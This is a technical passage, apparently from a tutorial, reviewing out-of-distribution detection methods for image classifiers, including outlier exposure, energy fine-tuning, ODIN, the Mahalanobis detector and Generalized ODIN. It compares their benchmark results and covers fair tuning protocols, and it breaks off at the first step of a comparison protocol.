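Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 40-layer Wide ResNet normally on each ID dataset, then fine-tuned it with the OE loss for 10 epochs, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5 for images. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, the auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures scraped from the web. For Tiny ImageNet, they came from ImageNet-22K, the full version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, minus the images in the usual thousand-class version.

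Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich point out in the code repository for their outlier exposure (OE) paper that OE, unlike ODIN, doesn't need a separate model or separate tuning for each outlier set. They use the same fine-tuned network for every test.

Training with the OE loss from the start gave better results than fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had a classification error of 5.16% and an average FPR95 of 34.9%. Fine-tuning left the error about the same, at 5.27%, and cut the FPR95 to 9.5%. The network trained with outliers from the start had an error of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues still used fine-tuning for their main experiments, because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory.

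PyTorch-OOD's *Outlier Exposure* is a code example for CIFAR-10 that includes the training loop. It can start from a network pretrained on downsized ImageNet images.

### The 2018 results

Outlier exposure lowered the average FPR95 over eight outlier sets, with outliers as the positive class, from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10, from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.3% to 14.0% on Tiny ImageNet. The networks were small by today's standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

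The averages hide a big difference between near and far outliers:

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 network, MSP → OE | CIFAR-100 network, MSP → OE |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with values of −1 or 1 | 47.6% → 0.5% | 39.0% → 17.1% |
| House numbers | 28.8% → 4.8% | 69.3% → 42.9% |
| Textures | 42.8% → 12.2% | 71.5% → 54.4% |
| Places365 scenes | 47.5% → 17.3% | 70.4% → 49.8% |
| LSUN scenes | 38.7% → 12.1% | 74.0% → 57.5% |
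| The other CIFAR dataset | 43.5% → 28.0% | 64.9% → 62.1% |

After training with OE, the binary noise that the MSP had failed to detect on CIFAR-10 became almost trivial to detect. The auxiliary set contains only photographs, so the uncertainty does spread beyond the kinds of image used in training. But OE barely helped the CIFAR-100 network detect CIFAR-10 images, raising its AUROC from 75.4% to 75.7%. OE helps least with these near outliers, which ODIN also barely helped with.

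### GAN-made outliers

Lee and colleagues penalised confidence on outliers before OE did, in their 2017 paper on confidence-calibrated training. They added a "confidence loss" to the usual one, defined as the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction, which equals $H(\mathcal{U};p) - \ln K$. The constant $\ln K$ has no gradient, so the two methods train the network in exactly the same way when given the same outliers, but they get their outliers from different sources.

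Lee and colleagues thought it infeasible to sample every kind of outlier and proposed making the useful ones with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In an ordinary GAN, a generator $G$ makes images and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. Lee and colleagues gave the generator a second job:

$$\min_G\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\text{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\Vert\,p(x))\big]$$

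The first term rewards the generator for images that pass for training data, and the second for images that the classifier labels with low confidence. These goals conflict, so the generator settles on images at the edge of the training distribution. Training alternates between the GAN and the classifier, which learns to give low-confidence predictions on the generator's latest images.

At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, this method raised the share of LSUN scenes detected by a VGGNet trained on CIFAR-10 from 14.0% to 39.1%. For a network trained on house numbers, the share rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. However, Lee and colleagues chose their settings using 1,000 images from each outlier set, so the method used some information about the test distribution.

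Hendrycks and colleagues removed that help. They ran Lee and colleagues' code with its default settings on a Wide ResNet and used one network for all the outlier sets. Then they fine-tuned the GAN-trained network with OE on real images.

| Trained on | Measure | MSP | With GAN outliers | With GAN outliers, then OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
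| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The GAN's outliers raised AUROC slightly but worsened FPR95 on CIFAR-10. Most of the improvement came from real images. The last column doesn't show the effect of OE alone, because the network had already been trained on the GAN's outliers, but they probably don't explain the gain, since they didn't produce it by themselves. The GANs of 2018 were also poor at generating images much more varied than CIFAR's, so Hendrycks and colleagues didn't try the comparison on Tiny ImageNet.

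### Noise is an easy cue

The easiest auxiliary outliers to make are ID images with noise added. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this and found that the classifier soon memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. This is unsurprising given the formula for the best prediction. If the noise alone separates the two sets, a network can reach the lowest possible loss by using only the noise, without learning anything about what the images show.

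Less obvious cues can cause the same problem. If the ID images are square crops of photographs and the auxiliary images have white borders or were resized with a different program, the network can score well in training by detecting borders or blur. Both sets should go through the same cropping, resizing and augmentation. A quick test is to train a tiny classifier to separate the two sets using only brightness and edge statistics. If it succeeds, the auxiliary set probably has a problem.

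### Near and varied outliers work better

Lee and colleagues showed the value of near outliers with a toy problem. They trained a small network on two Gaussian classes in the plane and 100 outlier points. When they drew the outliers from a square with sides of 100 units, the network stayed overconfident in regions next to the classes. When they drew the same number from a square with sides of 40, its confidence was high only near the classes, even outside the square, where there were no outliers. An image has thousands of colour values, so filling the whole space with outliers would take impractically many.

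Their experiments with real outliers show how badly a narrow set can fail. These are the shares of outliers caught by a VGGNet when it accepts 95% of ID images:

| Trained on | Auxiliary outliers | Test outliers | Ordinary training | With auxiliary outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | house numbers | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
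| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| house numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| house numbers | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained with house numbers as outliers learned to detect only house numbers, and became slightly worse at detecting every other kind of outlier except noise. Swapping the two datasets worked perfectly. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary a lot, and almost any of their common properties will separate them from digits.

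*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compares three auxiliary sets, with Tiny ImageNet as the independent test, and finds the same ranking. Artificially generated near outliers worked best, then ordinary CIFAR-100 images, then house numbers. But even house numbers did better than no outliers, so Lee and colleagues' negative result may be partly due to their weak starting network.

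Variety matters as well as closeness. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on outliers from only some of CIFAR-100's classes. The average AUPR rose from 78.5% with ten classes to 85.1% with 30, but only to 85.3% with 50. Each extra class can also bring in 500 more training images, so this test doesn't cleanly separate variety from quantity.

A better comparison uses auxiliary sets of the same size. A CIFAR-100 network hardly improved on the baseline when its auxiliary set was CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which cover only ten classes. But cutting the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset down to 50,000 images made a negligible difference to detection, so that number is evidently enough if the images are varied enough.

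Even a varied set of outlier photographs doesn't cover every kind of OOD image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TIN-597, a set of small images from several hundred ImageNet classes. OE improved detection on most test sets that contain new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which are very different from natural photographs. The paper also argues that OE may make a classifier unsure about unusual ID images. A classifier should still recognise a dog in a sketch or in fog, and training it to be uncertain over a huge range of inputs makes that harder. Anyone using OE should therefore measure accuracy on blurred, corrupted or restyled ID images as well as on the standard test set, where the loss of accuracy was small.

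Outlier exposure (OE) is also limited by scale. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* reports that the method's inventors couldn't get it to work on full-resolution ImageNet with a thousand classes.

### When a few outlier images are enough

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, found that 256 random outlier images were enough to beat the previous state of the art on an ImageNet benchmark. A single well-chosen image gave an AUROC of 79.3%. These results suggest that using millions of outlier images may be unnecessary.

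The task, however, was different from the usual one. In the "one versus rest" benchmark, one class counts as normal and images of all the other classes are anomalies, so the network doesn't have to tell several normal classes apart. Liznerski and colleagues trained an ordinary two-way classifier to separate, say, aeroplanes from random photographs. A few outlier examples can help a lot here because the normal class is narrow and the test anomalies are natural photographs much like the outliers used in training.

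With fewer than 32 outlier images, or with uninformative ones, a one-class method did better than the two-way classifier. It computes an output vector $\phi(x)$ for each image and applies these losses:

$$\text{normal image: } \lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{outlier: } -\log\big(1-e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}\big)$$

Training moves normal images towards zero and outliers away from it. An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 2.35 to the loss, while one at 3 adds only 0.05, so outliers that are already far away have little influence. The method learns a closed region around the normal class, whereas a two-way classifier learns a single boundary between the normal images and the particular outliers in its training set.

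Liznerski and colleagues also identified settings where a few random images don't suffice:

- When they combined many classes into one diverse normal class and held out a single class as the anomaly, the methods needed more outliers to reach their best performance.
- On textures, and on photographs of manufactured parts where the anomaly is a small defect such as a damaged screw, random natural images taught the network little.
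- On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the two-way classifier needed a lot of outlier data, while the one-class method was competitive with one image.

A CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 classifier has diverse ID images, so it is closer to the first of these settings than to one versus rest. The gain Hendrycks and colleagues found when they increased the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30 is consistent with this. I would not cut an auxiliary set to 256 images based on the one-versus-rest results.

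CLIP can detect anomalous images without any training images, normal or outlier. The method compares each image with two captions, "a photo of a" followed by the normal class and "a photo of something". The better the second caption fits relative to the first, the more anomalous the image is rated. This set a new best result on both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet versions of the benchmark.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

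The auxiliary set behind the best-known OE results is no longer officially available. Its creators built it by entering about 75,000 nouns from WordNet, a lexical database, into image search engines. In 2020, Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu showed that the labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. MIT removed the dataset and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies (The Next Web, 2020). Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credits the study with the withdrawal. The creators said the images were too numerous and too small for people to find all the offensive ones by eye.

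The usual substitute is 300K Random Images, a subset that Hendrycks and colleagues offer in their repository. They removed images from the CIFAR, Places and LSUN classes and those with divisive metadata. PyTorch-OOD's example also uses this subset. Since 50,000 images worked nearly as well as the full collection, 300,000 should be enough.

But the subset's images still come from the withdrawn dataset, so using it doesn't satisfy a strict reading of MIT's request. TIN-597 doesn't have this problem because its images come from ImageNet.

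### Overlap between auxiliary and test outliers

If the auxiliary set contains the same things as the test outliers, a good result may only show that the network recognises what it was trained on. *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* (2023) states the usual rule that the two sets should not overlap in a fair evaluation, but it is less clear what counts as overlap.

In the original experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues removed from 80 Million Tiny Images every picture that also appears in the CIFAR datasets, which was necessary because the CIFAR images came from that collection. This guarantees that no test image appears in training, but it doesn't remove other pictures of the same things. A collection built from 75,000 nouns surely contains plenty of apples, bridges and bedrooms. The "unseen" outliers in those experiments were therefore new images, but they may have shown kinds of object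 that also appeared in training.

The results suggest that shared content isn't the main reason for OE's success. OE almost eliminated the CIFAR-10 network's false positives on binary noise, which doesn't occur in the auxiliary set of web photographs. That set must contain many cats, ships and lorries, yet OE hardly improved the CIFAR-100 network's detection of CIFAR-10 images. The gains on scenes are harder to interpret, because the auxiliary set probably included many similar scenes.

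The 300K subset deals with the problem more thoroughly by removing whole classes. A CIFAR-10 network trained with it has to detect CIFAR-100 images without having trained on outliers from those classes. The same cleaning also removes overlap between the auxiliary outliers and the ID classes. When a dog image is equally common in both sets, the loss is lowest when the network assigns the dog class a probability of 70%, and dogs in general become harder to tell from outliers.

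*Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) proposes a loss that tolerates such contamination, for cases where cleaning isn't practical. It replaces the logarithm in the OE term with a polynomial from its Taylor series:

$$-\log p_c = (1-p_c) + \frac{(1-p_c)^2}{2} + \frac{(1-p_c)^3}{3} + \dots$$

If the series stops after two terms, the prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine has a loss of 1.34, against 1.31 for a uniform prediction. With the logarithm, the losses were 4.15 and 2.30. A misfiled dog image that the network confidently recognises therefore affects training much less. Real outliers also have less effect, so the number of terms has to suit the quality of the data.

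### The energy score and energy fine-tuning

The MSP and the OE loss both ignore the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues' energy score uses it. The energy of an image is that score with its sign reversed,

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{z_c(x)}$$

and a low energy means that the image is familiar. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.41, and logits of −8, −9 and −10 have an energy of 7.59, although both give a top probability of 67%. The two scores are closely related, since $\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c z_c(x) + E(x)$. Adding the largest logit cancels the level that the energy had kept.

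The name comes from physics, where states with lower energy are more probable. If the network defined a density proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, ranking images by energy would be the same as ranking them by density. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because the classification loss is also indifferent to the level of the logits. Energy fine-tuning supplies the missing constraint. It keeps the classification loss and adds, with a small weight,

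$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[\max\big(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}}\big)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max\big(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x')\big)^2\Big]$$

The energy loss pushes the energies of ID images below $m_{\text{in}}$ and those of auxiliary outliers above a higher margin, $m_{\text{out}}$. With margins of −25 and −7, an ID image at −20 adds $5^2 = 25$ to the loss, and an outlier at −10 adds $3^2 = 9$. An ID image at −26 and an outlier at −5 add nothing, so they produce no gradient from this loss. The OE term, by contrast, produces a gradient for an outlier until its prediction is exactly uniform.

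Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Wide ResNets. The figures are average FPR95 over six outlier sets, this time with ID as the positive class:

| Score and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Energy, ordinary training | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| MSP, outlier exposure | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy, energy fine-tuning | 3.3% | 47.6% |

Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from the auxiliary outliers, and changing the score and loss adds another five points. All six outlier sets were scenes, textures or house numbers, so the comparison gives little evidence about near outliers. The method also needs two margins, whose suitable values depend on the scale of the network's logits.

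### Mining and synthesising outliers

Once a network gives nearly uniform predictions on most of its auxiliary images, those images contribute almost no gradient. Outlier mining selects the auxiliary images that the current network still scores as in-distribution and trains mainly on them. This follows from the finding that near outliers are the most useful for training. It also makes contamination worse, because if dogs are an in-distribution class, any dogs in the auxiliary set will be among the images selected.

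Synthesizing outliers avoids the need to collect them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys such methods, many of which generate feature vectors instead of images. VOS samples from low-likelihood regions of the ID feature space. It assumes Gaussian classes, much as the Mahalanobis detector does, and the same doubts apply about whether real features are Gaussian. NPOS drops that assumption and uses a non-parametric density estimate to find ID samples near the boundary.

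The more recent HamOS places the features on a sphere and generates a chain of artificial outliers, each starting from the last. The distance to the nearest ID features guides each step, so the chain moves toward regions with few training images. HamOS takes these steps using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that treats the current point like a particle with momentum, which lets it travel farther than a random walk would.

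Other methods generate images. SHIFT uses CLIP and a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace the object in an ID photograph with something that suits the background. Such an image is a near outlier by construction, and the network can't easily use the unchanged background to identify it. Lu and colleagues note that keeping the quality of the generated images high is still difficult. If a patch is badly blended, the network could learn to detect the patch instead of the unfamiliar object.

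## Tuning and comparing the detectors fairly

ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector did well in their main published results partly because they were tuned on the same kind of outliers they were tested on. For each outlier set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images and tried ODIN with ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 out of 210, then tested it on the rest of the same set. Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector's $\varepsilon$ and layer weights in much the same way.

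A detector tuned and tested on house numbers has an advantage that it won't have in use, when nobody knows what the next outlier will be. This isn't leakage in the narrowest sense, because the tuning and test images are different. Each row of the results can also come from a differently tuned detector, while a user has to pick one detector. Lee and colleagues object in their introduction that tuning ODIN on outliers is often impossible, but their best-known figures for both methods come from this kind of tuning.

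Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a stricter test with three datasets: the ID images, one outlier set for fitting the detector and a different outlier set for testing it. According to *Generalized ODIN*, ODIN outperformed several popular alternatives, including averaging the predictions of several networks, in that comparison of 15 methods.

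### ODIN's defence

Liang and colleagues answer the objection in the ODIN paper. They write that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant", and they support this claim in an appendix.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that ODIN is insensitive to the temperature $T$ once $T$ is large, so a user can usually set it to 1000 without tuning it.

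The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters more. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, tuning it on the wrong set raised the FPR95 by more than half on LSUN crops and nearly doubled it on shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, although ODIN still did far better than the MSP. These were mild tests, because all the images were photographs of everyday objects and scenes.

### Tuning on adversarial images

In a harder check, Lee and colleagues made adversarial images from ID images with the fast gradient sign attack, tuned both detectors to separate these from the originals, and then tested on the usual outliers. This tuning needs no outlier data. The table shows the share of outliers caught at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. In each pair, the first figure is for tuning on the same kind of outliers as in the test, and the second is for tuning on adversarial images.

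| Network | Trained on | Outliers | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 66.6% | 96.2% → 92.9% | 97.2% → 97.2% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 17.6% | 42.6% → 43.2% | 86.6% → 87.2% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 26.7% | 70.6% → 39.8% | 82.5% → 62.2% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 32.5% | 86.6% → 40.3% | 96.4% → 75.8% |
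| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 45.6% → 31.6% | 90.9% → 56.6% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 20.3% | 62.7% → 12.2% | 91.9% → 41.9% |
| Average of all 18 tests | | | 48.1% | 72.0% → 60.9% | 94.7% → 86.2% |

The ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 is the worst case. With house numbers as the outliers, the Mahalanobis detector goes from missing one outlier in twelve to missing more than half when it is tuned on adversarial images. ODIN tuned the same way does worse than the MSP, which needs no tuning.

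Lee and colleagues were more optimistic, noting that their detector tuned on adversarial images beats even ODIN tuned on real outliers. Measured by the share of outliers caught, it does so in 15 of the 18 tests. The three exceptions are among the four tests that use house numbers as outliers.

The averages support the claim that the Mahalanobis detector was better than ODIN on these networks, whichever way the two were tuned, but they don't support the size of the headline results. Somewhat surprisingly, ODIN loses more on average than the Mahalanobis detector, even though ODIN has only two settings and the Mahalanobis detector has a weight for every layer. Having few settings evidently doesn't protect a method if its results are as sensitive to one of them as ODIN's are to $\varepsilon$.

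Adversarial images are an odd stand-in for outliers, because each one shows a known class with a faint pattern added. A detector tuned on them may rely on features that respond to that pattern but don't necessarily help it detect unfamiliar objects.

### Generalized ODIN

*Generalized ODIN* removes the outliers from tuning altogether, with a new output layer and a new rule for choosing $\varepsilon$. The output layer starts from the observation that a softmax takes for granted that the image is ID. Writing $d_{\text{in}}$ for "this image is in-distribution", the probability that a classifier reports is really

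$$p(c\,|\,d_{\text{in}},x) = \frac{p(c,\,d_{\text{in}}\,|\,x)}{p(d_{\text{in}}\,|\,x)}$$

Suppose an outlier has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being both in-distribution and a dog. The classifier's probability for "dog" is 0.09/0.10, or 90%. The numerator, 9%, would be a much better detection score.

Nobody can read the two parts off an ordinary network, so *Generalized ODIN* builds the division into the logits:

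$$z_c(x) = \frac{h_c(x)}{g(x)}$$

Here $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the features by an extra linear layer, a normalisation step and a sigmoid. The most robust version, DeConf-C, defines $h_c(x)$ as the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned vector for class $c$. The network trains on labelled ID images with the usual classification loss. For detection, the user discards $g$ and takes the largest $h_c(x)$ as the score.

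During training, the network can reduce its loss on an image either by raising the correct class's $h_c$ or by lowering $g$, which acts as a temperature that the network sets separately for each image. Lowering $g$ widens the gaps between all the logits. The network can easily produce a high $h_c$ for a typical image of a dog, but for an unusual one, lowering $g$ is easier. Both $h_c$ and $g$ should therefore be small for images far from most of the training data. But the paper acknowledges that nothing forces $g$ to behave like a probability of being ID, so this argument only motivates the method, and tests have to provide the evidence.

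The rule for the input step is simpler. It picks the $\varepsilon$ that gives held-out ID images the highest total score after the step:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in \text{ID validation}} S(\tilde x)$$

The search covers six values from 0.0025 to 0.08, and the user can halve the chosen value in case it is too large. The rule relies on Liang and colleagues' observation that the step raises ID scores more than outlier scores. It doesn't measure the step's effect on outliers, so it can't detect a network where that observation fails. The search also can't turn the step off, because zero isn't one of the six values.

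*Generalized ODIN* compares DeConf-C with ODIN at a fixed temperature of 1000 and the Mahalanobis detector with equal layer weights. All three use the new rule for $\varepsilon$. The "tuned" columns repeat Lee and colleagues' figures for detectors tuned on the test's own outliers. All the networks are DenseNets, and the figures are again shares of outliers caught.

| Trained on | Outliers | ODIN, tuned | ODIN, no outliers | Mahalanobis, tuned | Mahalanobis, no outliers | DeConf-C, no outliers |
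|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 92.4% | 51.9% | 95.0% | 90.9% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 96.2% | 59.2% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 86.2% | 48.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 42.6% | 59.4% | 86.6% | 82.0% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 41.2% | 64.0% | 91.4% | 82.6% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 70.6% | 35.3% | 82.5% | 43.3% | 77.0% |

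DeConf-C beats the tuned Mahalanobis detector in five of the six tests without using any outliers for training or tuning. The other differences are harder to interpret because the tuned and untuned figures come from separately trained networks. ODIN improved on two CIFAR-100 tests without outliers for tuning, which can only be due to the networks or the implementation. On CIFAR-10, the new $\varepsilon$ rule seems to work poorly for ODIN, whose AUROC was below the MSP's on five of eight outlier sets.

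DeConf-C requires training the classifier with the new output layer, so it can't directly replace ODIN on a classifier that is already trained. It also lowered a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.5% to 75.8%.

A larger test in the same paper is less flattering, and more informative. DomainNet contains 345 classes in several styles, including photographs and sketches. The ID set was photographs of about half the classes. These are AUROC figures:

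| Test images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| Sketches of the training classes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| Quick drawings of the training classes | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 96.9% |

The MSP was the best of the four at detecting new classes, which is the task most people have in mind. ODIN and DeConf-C were better at detecting a change of style. Under the usual definition a sketch of a known class is still ID, so in a deployed system many of those detections would be false alarms. (The Mahalanobis detector may have suffered from the equal layer weights.)

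Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found the same pattern in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, where they tested a version of Generalized ODIN on small classifiers. When the outliers came from other datasets, its average AUROC was 97.2%, compared with 93.4% for the MSP. In tests with held-out classes, it averaged 86.2%, compared with 88.9% for the MSP.

### Rankings under a shared protocol

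Tajwar and colleagues compared the detectors on 16 pairs of ID and outlier datasets, using the same network design and training procedure throughout. Without tuning on outliers, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector each had a higher AUROC than the MSP on 14 pairs, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12. With tuning on outliers for both, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 11. These counts don't show how large the differences were, but they suggest that unfair tuning didn't cause the Mahalanobis detector's lead over ODIN on small images.

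They also built two toy datasets to show that neither kind of score can be best on every dataset. In one, the outliers lie far from both the ID points and the decision boundary. The MSP has an AUROC of 0% there, and the distance to the nearest training point has 100%. In the other, the outliers lie close to the boundary, with a few stray ID points beside them. The MSP has 100% there, and the distance has 32.5%. This reversal occurs even in two dimensions, so better implementations won't remove it.

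OpenOOD, from Zhang and colleagues, is the nearest thing the field has to a common standard. It provides code, a public leaderboard and fixed datasets for each task:

| ID images | Near outliers | Far outliers | Outliers for tuning | Outliers for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | digits, house numbers, textures, Places365 | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes | TIN-597 |
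| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | same as above | same as above | TIN-597 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | same as above | same as above | none |

The classes in the last two columns don't overlap with those in the test. Zhang and colleagues admit that the training outliers in the first version of OpenOOD shared classes with the test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

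Some advantage remains even in version 1.5, because the tuning images for CIFAR come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also a near test set. The tuning and test images therefore share a source and any artifacts from resizing, which makes a good result on Tiny ImageNet alone slightly less trustworthy.

Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods and found that none was best on every dataset. Data augmentation during training, which changes the network and not the score, generally helped. They also tried a "full-spectrum" version of the task, where the ID test set includes blurred, corrupted or restyled images of known classes. All the current methods performed considerably worse on this version, as the DomainNet results would suggest.

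### Outlier exposure at a larger scale

Outlier exposure (OE) is hard to beat on the usual small benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and tested them on six outlier sets of scenes, textures and house numbers. OE raised the average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6%, with the MSP as the score in both cases.

They then trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and on three fine-grained datasets of birds, cars and aircraft. The outliers were new classes of the same general kind, such as unfamiliar bird species, split into easy and hard groups. They tried Places scenes and YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs, as auxiliary sets. They scored each image by its maximum logit, $\max_c z_c(x)$.

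| New classes, AUROC | Ordinary training | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, easy | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet, hard | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Birds, easy | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Birds, hard | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Average of all eight tests | 84.1% | 81.0% | 74.2% |

(The averages are recalculated from the eight rows, because the printed ones for OE don't match them.)

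OE helped slightly on ImageNet with Places and hurt everywhere else. Wang and colleagues attribute its success on small benchmarks largely to auxiliary images that lie close to the test outliers in feature space. That fits the scenes and textures in their test, but it doesn't explain why OE also worked on binary noise in the original experiments. For fine-grained classes, training on pictures of kitchens and beaches does little to help the network tell one warbler from another.

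More puzzlingly, YFCC15M did worse than Places despite being larger and more varied. One possible reason is contamination, since a big collection of web photographs will contain plenty of birds, cars and aircraft, and OE penalises the network for recognising them.

These results show that nobody in the study had a suitable auxiliary set, not that OE inherently fails with many classes. For a user, the practical effect is much the same.

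### Architecture and training recipe

The same score can go from useful to poor when somebody trains the classifier differently. Wang and colleagues varied the training of their CIFAR-10 network and measured the average AUROC over the same six outlier sets:

| Training | MSP | Energy score | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| Mixup | 87.8% | 83.5% | 75.5% |
| ARPL+CS | 93.1% | 95.2% | 83.4% |
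| Outlier exposure | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

Mixup trains on blends of two images with blended labels, and ARPL+CS learns points in feature space that lie far from every class. ODIN's first figure is doubtful because it doesn't match the 92.2% average of the row it summarises, but both of ODIN's figures are below the MSP's.

Mixup raised the classifier's accuracy slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%, but made all three detectors much worse. It also put the MSP ahead of the energy score. Wang and colleagues suggest that blended labels shrink the largest logits, which the energy score depends on. Anyone who downloads a classifier should therefore find out how it was trained before choosing a score.

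Architecture has a similar effect. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared about twenty scores on a VGG-13 convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer. They measured errors among accepted images instead of AUROC, and used a statistical test to find groups of scores that tied for best.

On the VGG-13, the energy score and maximum logit were among the best detectors for near outliers. For farther outliers, the best were scores based on the geometry of the features, such as the distance to the decision boundary or the similarity to a typical member of the class. On the transformer, the best were GradNorm and a method that measures the error in reconstructing an image's features from the main directions of the training features. The ranking also changed with the number of classes.

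Their explanation is that the VGG-13's features clustered tightly around the class means, so closeness to a class was informative, while the transformer's features kept more structure from pretraining and formed looser clusters. The evidence covers only two kinds of network and training sets of small images, so this is more a hypothesis about architectures than a rule. It agrees with the 2025 work on ImageNet transformers, where the Mahalanobis detector's error also depended heavily on the network.

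### Where the three methods stand

There is little reason to try ODIN first today. The energy score and maximum logit need one forward pass and no tuning, and they usually do at least as well. In Wang and colleagues' large-scale tests with ordinary training, ODIN's average AUROC was 76.3%, against 78.1% for the MSP and 79.3% for the maximum logit. The strongest case for using ODIN is when the training set is small. With a tenth of the training data and no outliers for tuning, it beat both the MSP and the Mahalanobis detector on 13 of Tajwar and colleagues' 16 dataset pairs, though they didn't test the energy score.

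The newer scores' lead over the MSP is also smaller than it looks. Most of the maximum logit's gain in Wang and colleagues' tests came from ImageNet-R, where it raised the AUROC from 80.5% to 86.7%. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of *known* ImageNet classes. On new ImageNet classes and bird species, the MSP (the 2016 baseline), maximum logit and energy score all averaged between 80.6% and 80.8%.

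The plain Mahalanobis detector is a risky choice. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier don't name it among the leading scores for either network, but they tested it without the length normalisation used in Mahalanobis++. That normalisation helps on most ImageNet classifiers, so the normalised version is worth trying on any pretrained network with suitable features. The layer ensemble is hard to justify without reliable outliers for fitting its weights.

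Outlier exposure is still the strongest of the three when the auxiliary images resemble the outliers that will appear in use and contain none of the in-distribution classes. If either condition fails, ordinary training may be better.

### A protocol for comparing detectors

A fair comparison costs little more than an unfair one. Most of the work is in deciding things before looking at the test results.

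1. **Split the data.** Keep some ID images out of training for setting the threshold, and keep the ID test images separate from those. OpenOOD uses 1,000 and 9,000 images for CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images, a threshold set to accept 95% of them will usually accept somewhere between 93.6% and 96.4% of new ID images, so use more if the false alarm rate matters.

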